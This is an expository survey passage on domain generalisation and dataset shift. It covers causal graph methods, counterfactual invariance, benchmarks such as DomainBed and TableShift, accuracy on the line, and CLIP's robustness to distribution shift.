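Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use selection diagrams to build predictors for hospitals that have supplied no data. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). The graph has two paths:

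smoking → lung cancer → chest pain

smoking → aspirin → chest pain

Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, and aspirin relieves chest pain. The data do not record smoking. Prescribing policy varies between hospitals, so the graph has an arrow from S to aspirin.

Graph pruning, as Subbaswamy and colleagues call it, keeps only the inputs that have a stable relationship to the target. In this example, it removes every input. How strongly aspirin use indicates smoking depends on the policy. What chest pain indicates also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which patients take aspirin, which relieves pain. A pruned model would therefore give every patient the same average risk.

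Their alternative, graph surgery, keeps both inputs and removes the unstable mechanism. It predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use to its recorded value without regard to smoking:

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) P(C | T, A)

Neither factor depends on the prescribing policy. The predictor no longer uses aspirin as a sign of smoking, only as something that can hide pain.

Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of nonsmokers have lung cancer. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 90% of those without it have no chest pain. The table shows the chance of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has no pain, at three hospitals with different policies. The ordinary model was trained on data from the first hospital.

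| Who gets aspirin | True risk | Ordinary model | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of smokers, 10% of others | 11.6% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| 50% of everyone | 6.9% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| 10% of smokers, 90% of others | 2.4% | 11.6% | 6.9% |

Surgery gives the right answer only where the policy ignores smoking, and at the first hospital it is clearly worse than the ordinary model. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery is the best of the predictors that carry over to every environment without adjustment. They also prove that, for certain graphs, it has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, but this graph does not meet their conditions.

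They tested the lung cancer graph on simulated patients. After training in ten environments with different prescribing policies, least squares had the lowest error under similar policies, but its error grew quickly as policies became less like those in training. Pruning and surgery both generalised beyond the training policies, and surgery was more accurate. In a second simulation, the effect of smoking on cancer varied instead of the prescribing policy. Pruning failed too, while surgery, which used only P(C | T, A), kept a nearly constant error. The simulated data came from the same graph that the method was given, so these results confirm the mathematics but are weak evidence of how well it would work in real hospitals.

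Subbaswamy and colleagues tested surgery on real data, using the bike rental data on which Rothenhäusler and colleagues had tried anchor regression. They did not know the true graph, so they proposed one in which the season changes the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind. Surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests, and anchor regression was best or tied for best in the other five. Surgery also had the highest error in two tests. With a guessed graph and moderate shifts, surgery was competitive but less dependable than anchor regression, which needs only an anchor.

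### Changing what should not matter

Text is harder to describe with a graph than a patient's records are, because its relevant features, such as topic and tone, are not separate columns in a table. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) needs only a coarse graph. It starts from a common check on language models, in which a tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and expects the predicted sentiment to stay the same.

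Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so a modeller cannot check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive constraints that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy on ordinary data. The right constraint depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If the text causes the label, it also depends on why Z and the label are correlated.

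| How the data arise | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) independent of Z given Y | Among texts with the same label, predictions have the same distribution for every Z |
| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label | f(X) independent of Z | Predictions have the same overall distribution for every Z |
| The text causes the label, and biased selection of examples links Z to the label | f(X) independent of Z given Y | As in the first row |

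The third row also requires that the parts of the text that Z affects carry no extra information about the label once Z and the rest of the text are known.

A film review is an example of the first row, since the reviewer's rating shapes the text. Let Z be the film's genre, and suppose that 70% of comedies and 40% of horror films in the data have good ratings. A perfect predictor would predict "good" for those same percentages of each genre. It would satisfy the constraint within each label, but requiring the same overall distribution of predictions for both genres would force it to make mistakes.

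Votes on whether a product review is helpful fit the second row, because readers vote after reading the text. Let Z be the review's sentiment. In an extreme case, all book reviews are positive and readers vote all of them helpful, while all clothing reviews are negative and readers vote only the well-written ones helpful. Half the reviews in each category are well written. The predictions of a predictor that judges only the writing have the same overall distribution for positive and negative reviews. Among the reviews voted helpful, however, all the negative ones are well written and only half the positive ones are. The constraint within each label would therefore penalise this predictor, which is the one the modeller wants.

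During training, the modeller penalises differences between the distributions of predictions, either overall or within each label. This requires a record of Z or a stand-in for it, such as a star rating for sentiment, but it doesn't require multiple training environments or edited pairs of texts. The constraint is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because a model's predictions could still change with Z in individual texts if the changes cancelled out across the dataset.

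Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, an early language model, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. One task was to predict a review's helpfulness, and the other was to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing", where the label causes the text. In both tasks, they varied the correlation between the label and the review's sentiment. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the correlation reversed, and on the helpfulness task it fell below chance. The penalty that matched the causal direction gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training data. On the "Clothing" task, the wrong penalty made the models more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

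They found the same pattern on MultiNLI, the dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used for group DRO, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. The penalty within each label greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty did not. These experiments are good evidence that the causal direction matters in practice, although the researchers created some of the shifts by choosing which reviews to include.

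Counterfactual invariance can also remove useful information. Enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment cannot use that extra detail. The best invariant predictor therefore does not always have the lowest worst-case risk.

### Bounding the error when the graph does not settle it

The graph and the training data often do not determine how well a predictor will do in a new environment. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the highest error that remains possible. They search over all sets of causal models that reproduce the training data and share the mechanisms that the selection diagram marks as the same. This maximum is the smallest upper bound on the error that is valid without further assumptions.

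The search is manageable when variables have few values. If X and Y are each 0 or 1 and X affects Y, hidden variables can only select one of four rules for Y: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model of the environment is then a list of probabilities for X and these rules. If two environments share the mechanism for Y, the rules must have the same probabilities in both. For larger problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms, and environments that share a mechanism use the same network weights for it. The bound then holds in the limit of unlimited data, but in practice it also depends on how well the optimisation works.

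Causal robust optimisation (CRO) uses the same search to train a classifier. It finds the environment where the current classifier performs worst, generates data from that environment, and retrains the classifier to lower its highest error over all the environments generated so far. It repeats these steps until the worst-case error stops increasing.

The researchers applied this to Colored MNIST, with a diagram in which only the mechanism for colour may change. In the first environment the search generated, colour matched the label almost perfectly, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next environment reversed that match, so a classifier trained on both had to use the digit's shape. The table gives the estimated worst-case error of each method.

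| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| IRM | 0.65 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| CRO | 0.25 |

An error of 0.25 is the best possible, because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. But Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is not direct, since only CRO had access to the diagram. Someone who knows that colour is the only unstable feature could simply remove it, and a network trained on greyscale images had the same worst-case error of 0.25. The bounds for the other methods may be more useful, because a modeller could use such bounds to audit a classifier that someone else trained.

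A simulated example in the same work shows how a graph can help when it is less obvious which variables to use. A predictor that used the target's causes was wrong 20% of the time in all three environments. One that also used an unstable variable was wrong at most 4% of the time in the two training environments but 49% of the time in the new one. A third predictor used only an effect of the target whose mechanism stayed the same. It was wrong at most 5% of the time in every environment, but someone who always predicted from causes would have excluded it.

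### When nobody knows the graph

Researchers seldom know the causal graph, which is the obvious objection to using one. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that a selection diagram requires even more knowledge than an ordinary graph, because it also shows which mechanisms two populations share. They reply that anyone who applies a finding in a new place already relies on assumptions of this kind. In their view, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and a diagram at least lets others criticise the assumptions.

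That is a good argument for stating assumptions, but researchers still need the missing knowledge. Data can help to some extent. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest using algorithms that infer parts of a graph from data, and researchers can test whether variables are independent where the graph says they should be. But as the language skills example shows, two diagrams can fit the same observations and lead to different answers.

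The modeller needs to know only where a difference might be, not how large it is. A cautious modeller can therefore add an S wherever there is doubt. This makes a wrong answer less likely but leaves less information for prediction. In the lung cancer example, if hospitals might also record chest pain differently, a second S points at chest pain, and surgery can then do no better than predict the average risk. Leaving out an S that belongs in the diagram is more dangerous, because the method will still return a formula and there may be no sign in the training data that it is wrong.

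The coarser assumptions that Veitch and colleagues use are easier to defend. A modeller can often say whether a label came before or after a text without listing everything that influenced either. The causal direction is not always clear, though, and their experiments show that choosing the wrong one can make a model worse.

Graph-based methods are therefore most useful when the modeller can name the expected change, such as a new prescribing policy. They protect less against changes nobody has anticipated.

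## Tests on real data

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the data, the rival methods and the settings for its first test. Many of the tests described so far also used simulated data or altered images. Independent comparisons under common rules have been less favourable, and most found that methods designed for changing environments do little better than ERM. Defenders of these methods reply that the datasets rarely contain the shifts the methods protect against.

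### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the best-known comparison, DomainBed. It has seven image datasets, each with several environments. They include Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, which consists of camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues' work. In a third, PACS, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

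Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including IRM and group DRO. On each dataset, they gave all nine the same type of network and 20 random draws of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

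Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM did better than the best published results on all four datasets for which they give a comparison. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. They suspect that ERM did better because they used a larger network, careful tuning and altered copies of the training images, and they accept that rival methods might benefit from the same changes. The earlier studies had therefore compared new methods with a weak version of ERM.

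### Choosing settings without the test environment

Modellers normally choose hyperparameters by training several models and keeping the one that is most accurate on held-out data. In domain generalisation there are no data from the new environment, so the choice has to rely on something else. DomainBed includes three procedures:

- Training validation keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
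- Leave-one-out selection omits each training environment in turn and keeps the settings that do best, on average, in the omitted one.
- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it shows how much better the choice could be.

The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments.

| Selection procedure | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Best method, all seven datasets |
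|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any selection procedure. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, but only with oracle selection.

In Colored MNIST, when the environment with the reversed colours is hidden, a network that uses colour correctly classifies about 85% of the held-out training images, while one that uses only shape correctly classifies at most 75%. Training validation therefore selects the network that uses colour, which is right only 10% of the time in the hidden environment. Even if IRM produces a good shape-based network under some settings, training validation will not select it.

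When either of the other environments is hidden, colour matches the label about half the time in the pooled training data, so ERM has to rely on shape and can reach about 75%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is about 53, close to the 52% that both methods scored. Leave-one-out selection is also a problem here because, with two training environments, it trains each candidate on only one, which provides no evidence of which features are stable.

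Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Such a rule needs an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. Validation on data from the old environments assumes that the new one is similar, which a user of IRM doubts.

Even with oracle selection, IRM averaged 69.0% on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

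### Later benchmarks

The published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* increased the number of algorithms to fourteen. Nastl and Hardt report that Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data. A low score does not show why a method failed, so *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposed splitting the error into components.

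*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that even under DomainBed's rules, information about the test environment can leak through the choice of hyperparameters. It recommends testing each trained model in several new environments, since hyperparameters that happen to suit one are less likely to suit them all.

The newest large comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods, choosing settings by training validation. The table shows average accuracy in new environments when the models used every available type of input, and the accuracy of a model trained on data from the new environment itself.

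| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors under different operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in different video collections | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That fits the sentiment task but seems too harsh for motor faults, where the best method was more than eight points better. However, picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gain a modeller could expect. The method MBCD beat ERM by more than four points in the kitchens but scored lowest on the motors, slightly below ERM, so someone with a new task would not know which method to choose.

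This study provides little evidence about causality, because Dong and colleagues do not present any of the eight methods as causal. Most of the methods try to balance the different inputs or to find features that look alike in every environment. The study does show that six years after DomainBed, ERM was still hard to beat consistently. The gap to models trained in the new environment was also usually larger than the gap between ERM and the best method.

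### Causal features in sixteen tabular tasks

IRM's disappointing results could come from the algorithm rather than the idea behind it. Nastl and Hardt tested the idea more directly by choosing the causal features themselves. They used sixteen classification tasks, fourteen of them from TableShift, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The variables, such as age and education, were easy to interpret.

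After consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, they sorted the features of each task by these rules:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- An arguably causal feature is one that meets the previous rule, one that affects the target but may also be affected by it, or one that plausibly but not certainly affects the target.
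- An anticausal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and it is hard to argue that it is a cause.

In the diabetes task, where the environments differ by race, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and health insurance were anticausal. The cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insurance.

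| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

They trained about 42,000 models on these sets, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks, robustness methods such as group DRO, and causal methods such as IRM and risk extrapolation. For each method, they chose the settings with the best validation accuracy in the training environments.

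| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features were at least as accurate as causal features in both, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features essentially predicted the most common label for everyone | 7 of 16 |
| All features had a significantly smaller loss of accuracy in the new environment than causal features | 7 of 16 |
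| Adding anticausal features to causal ones raised accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |
| Causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

The fourth row may be the most surprising, because the lower accuracy of causal features did not generally come with a smaller shift gap. Their gap was clearly smaller only in the hospital mortality task, where the model predicted the most common label for everyone. The accuracy of such a model changes only when that label becomes more or less common, so its stability has little value.

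Models that used only the anticausal features were no more accurate in the training environments than predicting the most common label, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these features to the causal ones helped in all five tasks.

One possible explanation is that accuracy ignores changes in probability that do not change the most likely label. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people have diabetes. High blood pressure and obesity each raise the chance to 28%, and together they raise it to 58%. A model given only one of these features would still predict "no diabetes" for everybody, while a model given both would predict diabetes for people with both conditions. This effect could make causal features seem less informative than they are. However, Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions when they used balanced accuracy, which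 gives each class equal weight.

Searching for the causes automatically did not help either. Nastl and Hardt applied ICP to six tasks, and it reported at least one cause in only one of them, which fits its tendency to return no causes. Another algorithm, PC, reported causes in four of fourteen tasks. For unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, although Nastl and Hardt regard this as an effect. None of the feature sets these algorithms found did better than the arguably causal features.

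### The exception and the limits of the study

Some of the features are probably in the wrong group, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models as checks. They removed one feature at a time from the causal set, added one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. No subset clearly beat the full set, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly.

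All the better subsets in ASSISTments left out the same feature, the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This gives little support to causal prediction, because the skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. One possibility is that students in different environments find different skills hard, which would make the relationship causal but not stable.

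The study does not refute the minimax result, as the paper acknowledges, because the data do not meet that result's conditions. The study's causal sets deliberately leave out doubtful causes, and the datasets may lack other causes. The arguably causal sets are more complete, but they can include features that the target also affects. Unrecorded common causes may also link features to the target. Each task also includes only the changes that happened to occur between its training and test data, which may be far from the worst case.

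These limits make the study a poor test of the theorem but a good test of the practical advice to use only known causes as inputs, because a modeller with a similar dataset would have the same incomplete list of causes and the same doubts about it. For such a modeller, the advice seems to be bad. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is now up to proponents of causal methods to provide real benchmark datasets where those methods succeed.

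They also suggest why using all the features works. They argue that if the environments contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, the best possible classifier in one is the best in all. Standard models often come close to that classifier on tabular data with few features, so they should then do well in every environment.

This argument works if the weights depend only on the features, as in the covariate shift described earlier, but it can fail if they depend on the label. In the earlier scan example, a patient with the finding had an 8% chance of being ill when 1% of the population had the disease. If 30% had it, the chance would be 79% and the best guess would change from "healthy" to "ill", even though the new population is only a reweighting of the old one. The explanation therefore assumes that P(Y|X) doesn't change enough between environments to change the most likely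 label. This is more plausible with more features, because the label then depends less on information missing from the data.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against that on shifted data. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, so models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data.

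The line is straight only after a change of scale called the probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. On this scale, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If a shift lowered every model by 0.5 on this scale, a model with 84% accuracy would fall to 69% and one with 98% would fall to 93%, so their order would stay the same.

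Miller and colleagues used R² to measure how closely the points fit the line.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
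| Camera-trap photographs, with networks first trained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, with networks trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 |

Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. If it held everywhere, a modeller could aim for the highest accuracy on familiar data, as ERM does. Even when the pattern holds, accuracy can still fall sharply on new data, as it did with the camera-trap photographs.

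The pattern fails for some shifts. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images, and the test images come from a hospital not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with about 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Much of the variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each type of model over ten training runs. This is underspecification on real medical data, because accuracy at the training hospitals hardly predicts which models will work at the new one.

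*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes Mania and Sra's explanation that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. The trend should appear if each case is about as likely in the new data as in the old and a weaker model is rarely correct on a case that a stronger model gets wrong. A strong model that relies on a misleading background would break the second condition.

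### Whether the benchmarks can show a benefit

If mild shifts explain the pattern, ERM's success on these datasets is weak evidence that it would succeed under harsher shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They therefore call a dataset that still shows the pattern misspecified as a test of robustness to spurious correlations.

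The earlier example of cows and camels shows how this can happen. The background was a slightly better guide than shape in the two training countries. The table compares the two rules in three possible test countries.

| Animals on their usual background in the test country | Accuracy of background rule | Accuracy of shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |

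In the first country, the correlation with the background has weakened slightly, but the background rule is still better. A benchmark built from that country would favour the rule that ERM learns and would show accuracy on the line. It could not reveal the danger of relying on the background, because the shift is too small to make that a mistake. The smoking example has the same kind of break-even point.

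Salaudeen and colleagues then audited widely used datasets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these came from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection that includes the camera-trap, satellite and tumour images above. Most showed accuracy on the line. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly observed that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the true relationship between image and label. If they are right, six of the seven datasets mostly contain covariate shift, for which ERM is often the right choice.

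Average accuracy can also hide a harmful spurious correlation. Suppose 70% of the photographs in a new country show animals on their usual background. One model is right for 95% of these and 40% of the rest, and another is right for 85% and 60%. The first model has the higher average, 78.5% against 77.5%, although it is much worse on the unusual backgrounds.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such hidden groups with a method called OODSelect. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets of the test data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. Some subsets contained more than half of the test set. The examples in the subsets were related in meaning, which suggests that the search did not just collect mislabelled images or chance errors. The result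 makes a straight line weaker evidence that spurious correlations are absent, even in benchmarks where ERM has the best average.

Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual correlation. Benchmarks with carefully checked labels may therefore give more reassuring results than ordinary hospital records would.

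These arguments show that the benchmarks are weak tests of robustness to spurious correlations, but not that causal methods would pass a stronger test. Ordinary accuracy doesn't identify the best model on Camelyon17, but that isn't evidence that IRM's penalty or an expert's list of causes would.

Datasets without accuracy on the line, where higher accuracy on familiar data does not reliably mean higher accuracy elsewhere, are likely to be hard for ERM. Testing only on them can show which method copes best with a harmful correlation, but not how often modellers will meet one. On the latter question, the many datasets with accuracy on the line are evidence in ERM's favour. The correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy elsewhere is an indirect measure, because it does not separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X).

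### Where causal methods might win

Nastl and Hardt name two real problems where research suggests causal methods could be useful. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where the asthma patients in Caruana and colleagues' data would no longer receive intensive care. The other is predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. A new system can change how staff record a patient's condition without changing the disease, which is close to the kind of shift the minimax result assumes. For images, they cite promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with a misleading cue.

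The Terra Incognita result should be treated with some caution because it depends on the method and the model-selection procedure. In DomainBed, with training-domain validation, IRM scored 47.9% on this dataset and ERM 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error. With oracle selection, ERM scored higher, at 52.7% to IRM's 50.9%.

The more convincing successes on real data are anchor regression on the intensive care databases and, with more reservations, its CVaR version on the New York taxi trips. Both methods limit the use of unstable features without excluding them, and neither tries to use only causes of the target as inputs. These results therefore support using differences between environments during training, but they do not establish the stronger claim that causal predictors generalise best.

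### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a change known to have altered some mechanisms but probably not the target's. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A new records system would also qualify. Researchers should choose the change before they know how well ERM performs under it. To test causal features specifically, they should also use data that include most of the target's known causes. Many of Nastl and Hardt's tasks lacked such data and so could not provide a clean test.

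The training environments need as much thought as the test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST. When the added training environment had colour matching the label for 70% of the images, all the baseline methods still performed far worse in the worst environment than in the typical one. Adding an environment with a reversed correlation, where colour matched the label for only 20% of the images, almost closed the gap. With the reversed environment, even ordinary training has evidence against relying on colour, so the test no longer separates the methods. An informative benchmark would vary the training environments enough to reveal which features are unstable, but would keep the largest changes for the test.

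Each method should have the same tuning budget and a rule for choosing settings without test data. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend selection criteria that reflect the intended use and warn against averaging over datasets. Listing results for each environment by the size of the change would show where a robust method starts to outperform ERM and how much less accurate it is when the change is smaller.

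To decide which method to use by default, a hospital would also need to know how often changes of that size occur. Estimating this requires a representative sample of real transfers between hospitals or years, including those in which little changes and ERM works well.

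## Large pretrained models and diverse training data

The methods described so far mostly take the training environments as given and change how a model learns from them. Another proposal is to keep ERM and change the data. If a training set covers enough countries, cameras and styles, few environments will be new to the model. In Dong and colleagues' tests, training on data from the new environment usually helped more than any special method. Varied data might also remove unstable correlations, because correlations that differ from place to place could cancel out.

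In the cows and camels example, cancelling can change which feature the best rule follows. With two countries, where 80% and 90% of animals stood on their usual background, the best rule followed the background whenever background and shape disagreed. If a modeller adds photographs from a hundred other countries and the pooled share falls to 60%, the best rule follows shape instead, because shape is still right 80% of the time. The new rule is right 80% of the time even in the country where only 20% of animals stand on their usual background.

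The background still matters, though. For a cow-like shape, the pooled data give an 86% chance of a cow on grass and 73% on sand. This correlation would disappear only if the share fell to 50%, and adding more countries will not achieve that if cows stand on grass more often than camels do in most of the world. A flexible network might also recognise the country from other details and apply that country's correlation, much as the X-ray networks recognised the hospital.

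### Why CLIP was robust

The best-known evidence for this proposal comes from CLIP. OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million images with text descriptions. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cow", without training on that classification task.

Networks trained on ImageNet typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the new collection made in the same way, while CLIP lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated the reason. They used a measure called effective robustness:

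effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the ImageNet trend predicts

The trend is the accuracy-on-the-line pattern that ordinary ImageNet models follow. Subtracting it keeps a model from looking robust merely because it is more accurate overall.

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations: the number of images, their distribution, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and CLIP's loss function. The number of images was already an unlikely explanation, since changing the amount of training data moves models along the line but not off it.

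To test the role of text, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The text gave no extra robustness. They also tried training without a language model on a collection of 15 million captioned photographs. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This matched the performance of CLIP's training.

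Researchers concluded that the variety of the training images explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Text helped indirectly, because using captions from the web avoids the need for people to label hundreds of millions of images consistently. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) went further, reporting that when the quantity and diversity of data were equal, highly accurate image-text models were less robust than ordinary classifiers.

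Adding sources does not always help, however. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that when a model is trained on a mixture of two sources, its effective robustness falls between those of models trained on each source alone. Adding a second source could therefore reduce robustness to a particular shift if the first source is the better one for that shift.

### Whether the test environments were new

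Sketches are a new environment for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common. Its success on sketches might therefore not be out-of-distribution generalisation.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues first searched LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, for images close to those in the tests. About 3.1% of the images in a standard test set of sketches had near duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

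The researchers then removed 8.3 million images that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet was, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%, so near duplicates could not explain most of CLIP's advantage. But they had removed only the closest matches, so if a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals could remain in the training data.

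*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, closed this gap a year later. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The dataset from the earlier experiment contained at least 11 million renditions. The researchers then built a new training set of 57 million images, almost all of them photographs, and cleaned the test sets in the same way. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on sets of equal size.

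| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone would not have closed the gap. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the experiment did not cover the largest datasets.

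The result weakens one half of the diversity proposal and supports the other. Training on varied photographs did not enable CLIP to recognise objects regardless of style, but including renditions in training worked very well, with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on them.

The model trained only on photographs also kept CLIP's usual effective robustness on other photographs, including a test set of household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. This test is much closer to the problem of the cow on the beach. Varied photographs may therefore help a lot when a model has to work at a new camera site, but a model that will face an entirely new kind of image still needs examples of it.

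### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Training on web-scale data does not remove correlations that hold nearly everywhere. For example, people carry umbrellas mostly when it rains, so an umbrella is a good sign of rain, but it misleads when someone is using it for shade. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such cues mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

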